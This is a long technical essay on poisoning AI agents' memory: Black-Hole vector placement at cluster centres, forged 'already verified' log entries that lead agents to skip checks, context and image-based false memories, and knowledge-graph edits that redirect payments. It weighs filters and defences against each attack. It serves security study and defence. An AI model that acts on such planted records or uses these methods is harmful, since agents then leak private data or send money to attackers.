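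A vector at the centre of the data can be closer to most vectors than any other vector is. Suppose every coordinate varies independently around zero with a variance of 1. The squared distance from a typical vector to the centre then averages *d*, the number of dimensions. The squared distance between two typical vectors averages 2*d*, because both deviate from the centre. With 768 dimensions, the centre is about 27.7 away and another vector about 39.2. In two or three dimensions, some vector would still happen to lie close by, but in 768, distances vary so little around their average that even the nearest of 100,000 vectors is usually farther away than the centre.

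The centre is also empty. *GICDM* (2026) explains that points with this distribution gather in a thin shell around the centre. The few slightly closer to the centre become natural hubs, and if someone deletes them, the next closest take their place. Li and colleagues found the same gap in real embeddings and called it the black-hole region. A vector planted there competes with almost no genuine vectors for retrieval.

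*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack on image search that used the same idea. It worked by averaging the vectors of 100 random captions and slightly altering an image until its vector was close to that average. The altered image came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, while the most frequently top-ranked unaltered image came first for 102. Someone with write access to the database could store the average as an image's vector without altering the image.

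### How many dimensions the attack needs

Li and colleagues prove a condition under which the centre beats every stored vector. They assume *n* vectors that follow a multivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The condition uses four quantities:

- *m*₁ is the total variance over all dimensions (the trace of Σ).
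- *m*₂ is the trace of Σ², which, for a given total, is larger when a few directions hold most of the variance.
- *L* is the variance in the widest direction (the largest eigenvalue of Σ).
- δ is the acceptable probability of failure.

With $t_1=\ln(2/\delta)$ and $t_2=\ln(2(n-1)/\delta)$, the condition is

$$2\left(m_1-2\sqrt{m_2t_2}\right)>\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\left(m_1+2\sqrt{m_2t_1}+2Lt_1\right)$$

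If the inequality holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the centre is closer to any given stored vector than all the other stored vectors are. The right side is an upper limit on the squared distance from that vector to the centre. The left side is a lower limit on the squared distance from that vector to its nearest neighbour among the stored vectors, and it uses the larger *t*₂ because it must hold for all *n* − 1 other vectors at once.

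For 100,000 vectors with independent coordinates of variance 1, and a failure probability of 0.01, *m*₁ and *m*₂ both equal the number of dimensions, *L* is 1, *t*₁ is about 5.30 and *t*₂ is about 16.81. Taking square roots of the two sides gives limits on the distances themselves.

| | 768 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| The centre lies within | 30.1 | 12.5 |
| Every other vector lies beyond | 32.9 | 6.0 |
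| Condition | Holds | Fails |

At 768 dimensions the centre must be the closest vector, because its largest likely distance is smaller than the smallest likely distance of any other vector. At 100 dimensions the two ranges overlap, so the theorem doesn't determine which vector is closest. With these settings, the ranges first stop overlapping at 463 dimensions.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the centre may still be the closest vector when the condition isn't met. Li and colleagues measured how often the centre was closest, using 100,000 real embeddings from each of three models, the smallest with only 384 dimensions. For 39% to 66% of the vectors, depending on the model, the centre of the whole store was closer than any other stored vector.

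Real embeddings are less even than those in the worked example, and the normal distribution describes them poorly. Using variances estimated from a real corpus, Li and colleagues calculated that the condition narrowly holds for a million vectors with 768 dimensions and δ = 0.1 (1.83 on the left, 1.70 on the right). If such vectors did follow a normal distribution, the centre would be closest for at least 90% of them. The measured 39% to 66% is far lower, even though that test had a tenth as many vectors. This is probably because embeddings of texts on the same subject lie close together, so many vectors have a real neighbour nearer than the centre.

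### Why cluster centres work better than one global centre

This bunching makes the centre of the whole store a poor position for an attacker. A refund question lies among the vectors of texts about payments. The global centre lies between payments, deliveries, complaints and every other subject, so it is farther from the question than the payment texts are. The centre of the payment texts alone is closer to the question, and Li and colleagues found that the middle of each cluster is almost as empty as the middle of the store.

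The attacker therefore exports the stored vectors and divides them with k-means, a method that groups vectors around a chosen number of averages. The attacker then places several vectors near each average, varies them with a little random noise, and attaches any text to them. Each cluster receives a number proportional to its size, so at a poisoning rate of 1%, a cluster of 1,000 vectors receives ten, enough to fill a top-ten list. The calculation took less than three hours for 100 million vectors on a single graphics processor.

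In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues tested both designs on samples of 100,000 vectors at this rate. Vectors at the global centre filled about 30% of the top-ten places, and vectors at cluster centres filled about 80%. This fits direct measurements of the geometry, in which the local centre of a cluster of about 100 vectors was the closest point to more than 84% of vectors by Euclidean distance and more than 74% by cosine. Cosine ignores length, which removes part of the centre's advantage. Results were nearly the same for questions that were not in the store as for stored texts, so an attacker does not need to see the questions.

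### Results on large collections

The experiments used three embedding models (Contriever, BGE and GTE), 3,000 sampled queries and FAISS, a widely used library for vector search. Li and colleagues tested four kinds of index, one that compares the query with every vector and three that search approximately. The standard poisoning rate was 1%. The stored texts came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, three public collections of questions and passages.

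They also tested an attacker who has no export of the store. This attacker collects surrogate questions from other sources, embeds them, and places vectors at the centres of the question clusters. The attacker must know which embedding model the store uses, because vectors from different models are not comparable. Even two versions of the same model can be incompatible. When Li and colleagues embedded the same questions with two versions of GTE, the two lists of top-ten results had nothing in common.

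The table gives the share of top-ten places that planted vectors held.

| Collection | Attack planned from an export | Attack planned from surrogate questions |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76.97% | 93.36% |
| Natural Questions | 52.91% | 81.45% |
| MS MARCO, 9 million documents | 54.87% | 38.99% |
| MS MARCO v2, 138 million documents | 63.99% | 81.53% |

In three of the four rows, the attacker who had never seen the store did better. Questions and documents are written differently, and an embedding model places them in somewhat different regions. Retrieval depends on a vector's distance to the questions, but an export shows only where the documents lie. For the largest collection, the surrogate set contained four million English web queries as well as questions from other benchmarks, none taken from the test questions.

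The surrogate attack is also less reliable. It failed in four of the tests by Li and colleagues, and on the smaller MS MARCO collection it did clearly worse than the attack that uses an export. Results also vary when an attacker can export only part of a store. With a tenth of the vectors, planted entries took 61.9% of the places on HotpotQA but only 19.3% on MS MARCO.

The choice of index made little difference. Results for a common graph-based index stayed within 10% of those for exact search in every setting tested, so rebuilding or replacing the index does not remove the planted vectors. The embedding model mattered more. In the first version's smaller test, the share under exact search ranged from 58% for GTE on MS MARCO to 95% for BGE on HotpotQA.

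Later changes to the store weakened the attack unevenly. After Li and colleagues added unrelated vectors equal to half the collection, the share on MS MARCO fell by only 1%, but on HotpotQA it dropped to 33%. They call the effect limited, which is hard to accept when the HotpotQA share fell by more than half. Planted vectors also did worse on questions with close matches among the genuine documents, though they still took many places in those results. Questions with exact answers in the store are therefore somewhat safer than those it covers thinly.

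Results for older kinds of data agree with the theorem. On three collections with 96 to 128 dimensions, made with earlier methods of representing images and text, planted vectors took only 11% to 26% of the places. Those collections also differ from modern embeddings in other ways, so the low dimension may not fully explain the result.

### What happens to the answers

A model can still give a good answer when a planted vector is retrieved. Li and colleagues tested whether retrieving planted vectors led to bad answers in LongRAG, a question-answering system that searches a vector database. They scored the answers by F1, which measures their word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

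| Test set | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.8 | 37.0 |
| 2WikiMQA | 44.5 | 33.3 |
| MuSiQue | 23.2 | 7.5 |

The system's F1 score fell by more than a quarter on HotpotQA and by about two thirds on MuSiQue. F1 measures only how well an answer overlaps with the correct one, so the model may have repeated the attacker's text or merely lacked the passages it needed.

If the test note about refunds turns up in response to a question about delivery times, the agent's model may well ignore it as irrelevant, but the note still takes a place in the results that the delivery rule would have had. That is enough for an attacker who wants to disable the agent's memory. An attacker who wants the agent to do something specific must also write a text that works even when the question is unrelated, and the Black-Hole experiments did not measure how often such a text succeeds.

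### Whether 1% is a small number

Li and colleagues describe the attack as injecting a small number of vectors, but 1% of the roughly nine million documents in MS MARCO is 90,000 vectors. The same rate would mean about 1.4 million vectors for the collection of 138 million, although the paper does not restate the rate for that test. An operator who tracks how many records arrive each day would probably notice that many writes.

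The attacker needs so many planted vectors because each one serves only one cluster. Most clusters in the experiments held between 500 and 1,000 vectors, so a rate of 1% supplies five to ten planted vectors per cluster, about enough to fill ten places. Raising the rate to 1.5% increased the planted vectors' share of places by less than half a percentage point. Lowering the rate to 0.1%, or 9,000 vectors on MS MARCO, reduced their share on that dataset to 15.17%, an average of one and a half places per question. That might be enough for an attacker who only needs the model to read one false record.

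An attacker who overwrote the vectors of existing records would leave the number of records unchanged, but Li and colleagues tested only insertion.

The attack is easier when the store is small, as a single agent's private memory may be. In a memory of 1,000 records, 1% is only ten records. In the smallest store that Li and colleagues measured, which had 100 vectors, the single global centre was the closest for 99% of them by Euclidean distance, so an attacker would not need clusters. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, summarizes a July 2026 study in which the attacker could write to a store of policy rules and knew the embedding model, but could not see the prompts. One planted rule, built around the centre of the expected questions, made up 1.6% of the store and entered the model's context in 17 of 20 tests. Twenty tests are too few to give a reliable rate.

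### Correcting the geometry

One defence is to transform all the vectors in a store so that those near the centre no longer have an advantage. Li and colleagues tried three of the corrections that researchers had developed for natural hubness. They measured the attacker's remaining share of the top ten results and how many of the original ten nearest vectors the search still returned.

| Correction | What it does | Attacker's share | Original results kept |
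|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalization | Rescales the numbers within each vector | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Centred L2 normalization | Subtracts the average vector, then sets every length to 1 | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | Rearranges the vectors on a sphere | 1–47% | 5–11% |

Z-score normalization does little to stop the attack, and noHub ruins the search. Centred L2 normalization is the only correction an operator might consider, but it loses between a quarter and two fifths of the original results. The real loss could be smaller, because this measure counts every change in the list as a loss, even if the replacement is just as useful. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in image search, such corrections did not stop hubs aimed at a single subject.

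### Counting how often each vector is retrieved

Planted vectors might also be detectable because the database returns them unusually often. Li and colleagues built a filter that checks for this. It divides the store into clusters, takes 0.1% of the vectors from each as probes (at least one per cluster), and retrieves the nearest neighbours of every probe. It then counts how many probes retrieved each stored vector. Most vectors are never retrieved, so the filter takes the median of the positive counts and removes every vector whose count is more than twice that median.

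The filter worked well against the attack planned from an export. It cut the attacker's share from 76.97% to 7.09% on HotpotQA, from 54.87% to 1.50% on MS MARCO, and from 52.91% to 1.63% on Natural Questions. The search still returned about 95% of the original results, and the missing ones presumably include natural hubs that the filter removed along with the planted ones. The probes took between 0.6 and 17 seconds with an approximate index, and from about half an hour to seven hours with exact search.

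The filter was much less effective against the surrogate attack, except on MS MARCO. The share fell only from 93.36% to 91.90% on HotpotQA and from 81.45% to 68.13% on Natural Questions, but it fell from 38.99% to 17.37% on MS MARCO.

The filter's probes are stored documents, whose vectors lie apart from those of users' questions. When the attacker plans from an export, the planted vectors lie at the centres of groups of documents, so many probes retrieve them and their counts rise. When the attacker plans from surrogate questions, the planted vectors lie close to users' questions. The probes rarely retrieve them because other documents are nearer, so their counts stay low, but users' questions still retrieve them.

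SeCon-RAG, a defence for systems that answer from retrieved documents, has the same weakness. Li and colleagues describe it as a filter that clusters the store and flags vectors too close to a cluster's centre, which repeats the attacker's own steps. With 10,000 clusters on HotpotQA, it flagged 98.3% of the planted vectors when the attacker had worked from an export, but only 13.5% when the attacker had used surrogate questions. The complete method, set out in *SeCon-RAG* (2025), is also demanding because a language model has to compare the content of documents with a collection of verified clean ones, which an operator would have to assemble first.

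### Probing with questions

A natural fix is to use real questions as probes. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from the network company Cisco that can do this. The scanner draws its probes from stored items, cluster centres and, where available, users' queries. Besides counting how often each vector is retrieved, it checks whether the vector turns up for questions on many unrelated subjects, whether small changes to the questions alter its count, and whether it has near-duplicates. The near-duplicate check could help detect the Black-Hole Attack, which leaves a tight group of vectors at each centre.

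In tests with ten planted hubs among about 5,000 images, the scanner placed nine among its ten most suspicious items and all ten in its top twenty. It also found all five hubs in a collection of financial texts. Each of these hubs attracted questions on all subjects and so had an extremely high count, whereas the Black-Hole vectors that Li and colleagues planted each attract only the questions around one cluster. When Habler and colleagues planted hubs aimed at single subjects alongside harmless hubs with wider reach, a general scan found none of the attacks because the harmless hubs filled its list of suspects. A scan restricted to the right subject found all the attacks, but an operator has to run one for every subject that might be a target. Habler and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs representative questions and may miss vectors with low counts.

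Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, apply a similar count before a record enters the store. Their gate keeps a set of sample questions, called sentinels, and counts how many would have the new record among their ten nearest. With 5,571 sentinels, the gate quarantines any record that is in the top ten for more than about four of them. It caught every planted hub that worked across all subjects and raised false alarms on about 1% of ordinary documents. Adding a document took about 3% longer with the gate.

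The gate is less accurate on natural hubs, the legitimate records that searches return most often. It flagged 86% of them in one collection and 94% in another. Natural hubs made up only 1% of each collection by definition, but wrongly quarantining them does more harm than their number suggests because searches return them so often. Geometry can't distinguish them from planted hubs, and Pathak and Sharma conclude that someone must check where such records came from.

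A Black-Hole vector might also get through this gate. If each cluster holds 500 to 1,000 vectors, a store of nine million vectors has 9,000 to 18,000 clusters, more than the gate had sentinels. Many planted vectors would then lie near one sentinel or none. Pathak and Sharma exclude attacks that spread a weak effect over many documents, so their results do not show whether the gate would stop Black-Hole vectors. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) cites an attack by Pathak that coordinates several documents to evade such checks.

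Direct writes bypass the gate and any other ingestion filter, so the operator would also have to run the same count regularly on the stored vectors. Pathak and Sharma recommend a periodic scan as a backup.

### Filtering the results of each question

Other defences filter search results and leave the store unchanged. TrustRAG divides the ten results for each question into two groups and discards the denser one, assuming that planted records resemble each other more than genuine ones do. In tests by Li and colleagues, it flagged 73.7% of the planted vectors when the attacker had an export and 58.3% when the attacker used surrogate questions. It was the only defence they tested that held up reasonably well against both attacks. But planted vectors had taken most of the ten places, so only one to three genuine documents remained after filtering, along with the planted ones it had missed. The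 planted vectors also stay in the store, so the filter has to catch them again at the next question.

*GuardRAG* (2026) addresses the shortage of genuine documents by retrieving more results than it needs, then removing duplicates and pruning suspicious clusters. It examined 900 cases drawn from three attacks and three datasets, and in 862 of them all the poisoned documents fell into one cluster. This pattern may not hold against an attacker who writes vectors directly and can scatter them a little more widely around each centre. The scattered vectors would lose some of their advantage in retrieval, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

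Many systems already use a reranker, a second model that sorts a longer list of retrieved texts by how well they answer the question, but it did not reliably keep out irrelevant planted texts in tests by Li and colleagues. They varied how many texts the reranker received. Longer lists improved the answers in a clean store, but the attack success rate stayed above 80% on all three test sets even with the longest list. They counted an attack as a success if at least one planted record was among the results, so the reranker may still have removed some of the others.

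### Later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the Black-Hole experiments or published a reply to them, although the code is public. Cisco's scanner predates the attack, which Pathak and Sharma neither cite nor test. The experiments used public collections of documents rather than the memory of a working agent. The most useful missing test is a simple run of the hit-count filter against the surrogate attack, with real user questions as probes. All the defences tested so far look for vectors in suspicious positions without checking that the vectors match their texts. Recomputing each vector from its text would expose a planted one wherever it lay.

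## Forging the records an agent takes for its own experience

Recomputing vectors would not expose a false record whose vector matches its text. The false text may concern the outside world, such as a changed refund limit, or the agent's own past work. An agent uses records of its past work to decide which steps it can skip, so a forged record can lead the agent to skip a safety check even if the record doesn't mention the check.

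### What an agent remembers about its own work

An agent's memory usually holds more than documents. Tian and colleagues describe three layers in MemoryOS: a queue of the latest exchanges, older exchanges grouped by topic with a summary of each group, and profiles of the user and the agent. Other agents keep plans, tool results and examples of finished tasks. EHRAgent, a research agent that works with electronic health records, looks up its earlier successes to use as examples.

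Karamchandani and colleagues divide this material between a general store, which holds facts and past examples, and a reasoning store, which holds decision logs, intermediate reasoning and the agent's reflections on its work. The agent treats an entry in the reasoning store as evidence that it has already done something.

Some agents also write their own procedures. In the system that *AdMem* (2026) describes, each procedure has a usefulness score that affects whether the agent retrieves it and whether it gets deleted during clean-up. A language model sets the score after reading text from the agent's surroundings. An outsider would have to mislead that model to change the score, but someone with write access to the database could edit it directly. *AdMem* raises the risk of misleading the model but does not test any attack.

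### A note that the account was already verified

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices. An invoice arrives with a new bank account, and company policy requires the agent to confirm a new account with a verification service before paying.

An attacker who can write to the agent's memory could insert a false fact, for example that the account belongs to the supplier. The policy still applies, so the agent calls the service and discovers the fraud. The attacker could instead insert a note in the style of the agent's own log, recording that the agent had verified this account last Tuesday and that the account passed. The policy then appears to be satisfied, so the agent skips the call, the only step that would have exposed the lie. The note contains no command for a filter to catch, and nothing else the agent can see contradicts it.

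An agent could protect itself by repeating every check, but Karamchandani and colleagues object that this would defeat the purpose of having a memory. Dash and colleagues describe a similar tension, in which eager saving and retrieval help agents with long tasks but also give attackers more openings. The objection to repeating checks is reasonable for routine steps but weaker for payments, where a second call to the verification service is a small burden compared with losing money to a thief.

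No experiment described here directly compares forged checks with forged facts. Karamchandani and colleagues did not test forged facts on the same tasks, and they decline to compare their success rates with earlier attacks because the attackers' goals and access differ.

An attacker with full write access could also change "failed" to "passed" in a genuine record. The record would keep its real date, identifiers and style, so the attacker would not need to imitate them. The experiments below add material or, in one study, alter images before the agent stores them, so they do not cover this case.

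### Getting the forged record retrieved

A forged record has no effect until the agent retrieves it. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first systematic attempt to make agents retrieve such records. The attacker inserts a few false examples into the store, each pairing an ordinary request with a harmful solution. All of these requests contain the same short trigger phrase. When a user's instruction contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the false examples and may imitate them. Otherwise, it behaves almost normally.

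A computer search chooses the trigger *x* by minimizing

$$-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-c_n\rVert+\frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar E(x)\rVert$$

Here *Q* is a sample of ordinary requests, *q* ⊕ *x* is a request with the trigger added, and *E* gives its embedding. The points *c*ₙ are the centres of *N* clusters of genuine records, *Ē*(*x*) is the average embedding of the triggered requests, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours triggers that move requests far from the genuine records, and the second favours those that bring the triggered requests close together. The search also requires the trigger to read naturally and to make the harmful action likely.

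The Black-Hole Attack places vectors at cluster centres so that everyone's questions retrieve them. AgentPoison does nearly the reverse, using an empty region that only requests with the trigger reach. A filter that counts how often ordinary questions retrieve each record would therefore probably miss AgentPoison's forged records.

Chen and colleagues tested three agents with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. In the table, "retrieved" means every example the agent retrieved was forged, and "acted on" is the share of those cases in which the agent chose the attacker's action. The ranges cover two kinds of retriever.

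| Agent | Forged records | Genuine records | Retrieved | Acted on, GPT-3.5 | Acted on, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | 23,000 | 78–84% | 65–69% | 93–95% |
| Question answering | 4 | 10,000 | 58–67% | 55–74% | about 22% |
| Health records | 2 | about 700 | 97–100% | 92–98% | 8–22% |

The paper's summary gives an average attack success rate above 80% at a poisoning rate below 0.1%. The 80% figure matches only the retrieval rate, which averaged 81.2%. After successful retrieval, the agents chose the attacker's action in 59.4% of cases on average. The 0.1% figure does not hold for the health-records agent, where two forged records among about 700 make a rate of roughly 0.3%. That agent originally had only four stored experiences, and Chen and colleagues added the rest because almost every attack they tried worked on such a small memory.

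Karamchandani and colleagues' attack, FARMA, needs no trigger. It first writes three false log entries in the vocabulary of the target task, so that ordinary requests on that task are likely to match them. Ten more rounds each add one entry to both stores, bringing the total to 23. The new entries cite earlier ones as precedent and add to a fabricated record of uneventful runs. This repetition makes some of the entries more likely to appear among the top results, and it makes the false practice look established.

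The paper doesn't report how often the agents retrieved these entries. On 100 harmless tasks, the health-records agent retrieved reasoning records 98% of the time and used them 63.3% of the time, so it does consult that store regularly. But the comparison runs without an attack started from an empty memory, so the forged entries probably had few genuine records to compete with. In the tests by Sunil and colleagues, even a few genuine records made a similar attack much less successful.

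An attacker without database access also has to get the false record stored. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* examined this step in four multimodal memory systems (MuRAG, NGMemory, AUGUSTUS and UniversalRAG), which store images as well as text. The attacker could only make imperceptible changes to images that a user shared. All four systems stored every attack entry with each of the five models the agent used. None validated entries, removed duplicates or looked for anomalies when writing to memory.

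These are research systems, so commercial products may check more, but a check would not necessarily have helped. When the researchers had a language model review each new image caption before storage, the attack succeeded just as often, because the false captions were fluent and plausible. The result mainly weakens the assumption that storing a false memory is much harder for attackers without database access.

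### Whether the agent acts on it

An agent may retrieve forged records far more often than it acts on them. The health-records agent in AgentPoison retrieved the forged examples almost every time with both models, but with Llama 3 it followed them in at most 22% of those cases.

Chen and colleagues also report that 62.6% of trials ended in the harm the attacker wanted, such as a collision. This figure probably includes ordinary mistakes. With Llama 3 and one of the retrievers, a rival attack called BadChain filled the question-answering agent's results with forged examples in only 1.2% of trials, and the agent never took the target action in those cases. Yet 45.1% of all the trials counted as harmful. Without any attack, the same agent answered 49% of questions wrongly. Chen and colleagues don't report how often agents produced harmful outcomes without an attack, which would help show how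 many of the harmful outcomes were ordinary mistakes. The driving agent provides better evidence because, with GPT-3.5 and no attack, it was right about 92% of the time. Under attack, 57% to 60% of its trials ended in harm.

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, placed false entries in the context of two web agents without using retrieval. In Agent-E, which has separate components for planning and operating the browser, they added steps to the plan. Browser-use has no separate planner, so they added entries to its history. GPT-4o made the decisions in both agents, and GPT-4o-mini handled the browsing.

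They first tested Agent-E with 15 tasks for each kind of goal and five runs per task:

| Attacker's goal | Added step unrelated to the task | Added step related to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Express a chosen opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% |
| Give a false answer to a factual question | 0% | 18.7% |
| Send private data to an outsider | 0% | 35.6% |

The success rate for stealing private data rose to 53.3% when the false steps led gradually from the user's request to the disclosure. For example, a request for a recipe might lead to a search for nearby restaurants, which would give the agent a reason to look up the user's address. The planner accepted steps it could plausibly have written itself but rejected those plainly unrelated to the request.

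A second test, on 45 web tasks, comes closest among these studies to measuring whether agents trust their own records more than outside text. The attacker wanted the user's name, date of birth and address. Without defences, instructions hidden in web pages and false steps in the plan both succeeded more than 80% of the time. Patlan and colleagues then marked web content as data in the prompt and added warnings about misuse. These defences sharply reduced the success of the web-page attacks, but false steps in the plan still succeeded in 46% of cases on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use. This is probably because both defences tell the model to distrust outside material, and the model treats the plan and the history as its own work.

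FARMA's results also depended on what else the agent could see. Karamchandani and colleagues ran each task twice, first with an empty memory and then with the forged records, and counted the attack as successful only if the agent acted carefully in the first run and did what the attacker wanted in the second. The health-records agent, which had to choose whether to import patient data with or without validation, skipped validation in all 50 trials with each of three models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The attack worked in only 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent, both with GPT-4o-mini. Those agents also had other evidence to consider, either two retrieved passages or three product listings.

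The payment agent resembles the health-records agent. It must decide whether to pay now or verify first, and nothing on the invoice contradicts the forged note. Karamchandani and colleagues also suspect that agents approving financial transactions are especially vulnerable, although they did not test one.

Retrieving the true record may not be enough to counter a planted entry. In an example from *ER-MIA* (2026), a model had both a genuine memory of a shop's advertising campaign and a planted entry denying it, and it replied that it had no information about a campaign. This is a single example, and the planted entry was an instruction rather than a forged record.

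In the image study, when the agent used GPT-4o, planted entries appeared among the results for 62.5% to 100% of test questions, depending on the memory system. The agent repeated the false claim for 37.5% to 81.3% of questions. All these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on only 16 questions.

The study also tested a second attack, which altered the image in a conversation whose text described a real event. Claude Haiku 4.5 retrieved the altered memory 80.8% of the time but gave the attacker's version in only 6.0% of cases. The quality score of its answers still fell from 0.552 to 0.475. In the first attack, the same model repeated the planted claim for 56.3% of questions, so an operator can't assume that a model that resists one kind of false memory will resist another.

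### Filters that look for forged reasoning

Karamchandani and colleagues tested three defences against FARMA: one that blocks suspicious words; A-MemGuard, which compares a new record with the agent's history and removes outliers; and their own filter, SENTINEL. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded. The A-MemGuard column gives results for the cheaper version, which uses fixed rules. On the health-records agent, the researchers also tested a version that uses a language model as a judge, and it did no better.

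| Agent | No defence | Keyword filter | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, all three models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | 48% | 48% | 38% | 0% |

The keyword filter failed because the forged entries only describe a completed check and contain no words such as "skip". A-MemGuard treats the majority of records as normal, and FARMA writes enough forged entries to make them the majority.

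SENTINEL has five layers, but only the last, the Reasoning Guard, stopped this attack. On the health-records agent, the attack's success rate returned to 100% without the guard and stayed at 0% with the guard alone. The layer that checks where a record came from had no effect because it relies on the label that the attack forges.

The guard gives each record a score

$$F=0.2\,(s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4+s_5)$$

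and rejects it if *F* is greater than 0.5. Each signal *s* can be at most 1, so at least three have to respond. They look for:

- reasoning that came from an external or unknown source
- a claim of more earlier runs than the store contains
- many phrases typical of forged logs
- a perfect record over a large number of runs
- the opening phrases that forged logs tend to use

The guard's list of typical phrases came from FARMA's own templates, so the guard was in effect built with knowledge of the attack. In a preliminary test, Karamchandani and colleagues let an attacker who knew the patterns reword the entries, and the guard gave no significant protection. The 0% in the table therefore applies only to an attacker who keeps the original wording.

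The count of earlier runs is also less useful against an attacker who writes directly to the database. Each forged entry includes a count equal to the number of forgeries before it. If the guard blocks the first forgeries, the counts in later ones are wrong, which reveals the attack. But an attacker who bypasses the guard when writing can store every entry, so the counts are consistent. The guard can still check records when the agent retrieves them, but the counts may no longer reveal the forgery.

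SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless records. Of these, 26 were written by hand and 300 came from the three test agents, so agents with a more formulaic style might trigger more false alarms. Even if SENTINEL scored perfectly, an operator would still need evidence the attacker can't edit, such as the verification service's own log, to establish that the agent made the check a record describes.

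### How much access the attackers had

*SMSR* (2026) gives a strict definition of an attacker with direct access. This attacker can insert records through a misconfigured database, a flaw that lets them run database commands, or a stolen backup that accepts additions, but cannot change or delete what is already there. The four main studies compare with this as follows:

| Study | Access in the experiment | How close it is to direct corruption |
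|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Inserts a few records and influences the user's instruction | Direct insertion, with an extra requirement |
| Karamchandani and colleagues | Adds entries through the agent's own write functions, in a simulation | Closer to a malicious plugin than to a database login |
| Patlan and colleagues | Adds entries directly to the model's context | A stand-in for several routes, including indirect injection |
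| *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* | Alters images before the agent stores them | No database access |

AgentPoison also requires someone to get the trigger into the user's instruction, which is a serious obstacle in practice. An attacker who can write vectors would not need a trigger, because they could give a forged log entry a vector close to that of the question about the new bank account, as with the test note in the refund example. None of the four studies combined a forged record with a vector the attacker had chosen, so an attacker with full database access might achieve higher retrieval rates than the studies report.

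Patlan and colleagues treat their method as a stand-in because attackers can gain access to stored context in several ways. They mention a publicly accessible database of the AI company DeepSeek that exposed chat histories and keys. They also cite their earlier attack on ElizaOS, a platform for financial agents. In that attack, they had no direct access to the store but used conversations to add false entries to a history shared between users. The entries later made the agent send cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallets.

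### Newer models

The four studies tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer models have since surpassed them all. Several studies have tested newer models, but their attackers use the agent's normal inputs. *MemPoison* (2026), for example, ran 1,227 cases on models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and passed every false memory through the agent's own memory software.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) planted invented facts about users in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through outside content. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the memories planted in that earlier study, and that the attack steered later conversations in 60% to 89% of cases. The steering rate is more relevant to direct corruption, which doesn't depend on the agent saving the memory.

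Evidence on whether newer models are harder to mislead is mixed. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* found GPT-5 more resistant than earlier generations, and Patlan and colleagues saw early signs that stronger reasoning models reject more false plans. In the image study, however, GPT-4.1 repeated planted claims for 81.3% of questions, compared with 56.3% for the older GPT-4o. It would be unwise to apply FARMA's 100% to a current model, or to assume that a current model is safe.

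*MemoryDojo* tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems and found all of them susceptible, to very different degrees. It also tracked false memories over a series of tasks and distinguished the original entry from later copies. Copies can arise when an agent acts on a false memory and then stores a record of what it did. For instance, if the payment agent trusts the forged note and pays, it may record that it paid this account without any problem. That record is true, the agent wrote it itself, and it supports the next payment to the thief even after someone deletes the forged note.

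## Altering entities and relations in a knowledge graph

An agent that pays invoices might look up a supplier's bank account in a knowledge graph. The agent often reaches a fact in the graph by following relations from other facts, so an attacker can change the answer to a question without altering anything named in the question.

### Four changes to a small graph

Suppose a company's graph holds four triples:

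- (V7 valve, comes from, Marlow Pumps)
- (Marlow Pumps, uses, account 11)
- (C3 crate, comes from, Marlow Plastics)
- (Marlow Plastics, uses, account 22)

An invoice for V7 valves arrives, and the agent looks up which account to pay. It follows two links in the graph, from the valve to its supplier and from the supplier to the account. The attacker owns Marlow Plastics, a real but minor supplier, and has write access to the graph.

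| Change | What the attacker does | Where the two steps lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | V7 → Marlow Pumps → account 11 | Account 11 |
| Add | Inserts (V7 valve, comes from, Marlow Plastics) | Also V7 → Marlow Plastics → account 22 | Account 11 or 22 |
| Delete | Removes (Marlow Pumps, uses, account 11) | V7 → Marlow Pumps → nothing | None |
| Redirect | Changes the account of Marlow Pumps from 11 to 22 | V7 → Marlow Pumps → account 22 | Account 22 |
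| Merge | Combines the two firms into one entity, Marlow Pumps | V7 → Marlow Pumps → accounts 11 and 22 | Account 11 or 22 |

After the addition or the merger, the graph contains two accounts, so the model has to choose one or ask a person. After the redirection, the graph contains only the attacker's account, with nothing to contradict it. The merger also affects questions about crates, because the combined entity has the relations of both firms.

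The deletion in the table leaves the agent without an answer, which a careful agent would report. Deleting a warning is more dangerous. Suppose the graph also held (Marlow Plastics, has status, payments on hold). If the agent were asked whether it may pay for the C3 crates, it would follow the graph from the crates to the supplier, find the hold and refuse. If someone deletes that triple, the agent finds no hold and pays.

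### Why one altered relation affects many questions

If Marlow Pumps supplies 40 parts, the agent relies on the triple that names Marlow's account to answer payment questions about all 40. Changing the account in that triple changes all 40 answers. Changing the supplier in the V7 valve's triple changes the payment answer for only that part, but it also changes whom the agent contacts about a faulty valve. The agent still correctly answers questions that don't depend on the altered triple, so an operator who checks a few unrelated questions won't notice the change.

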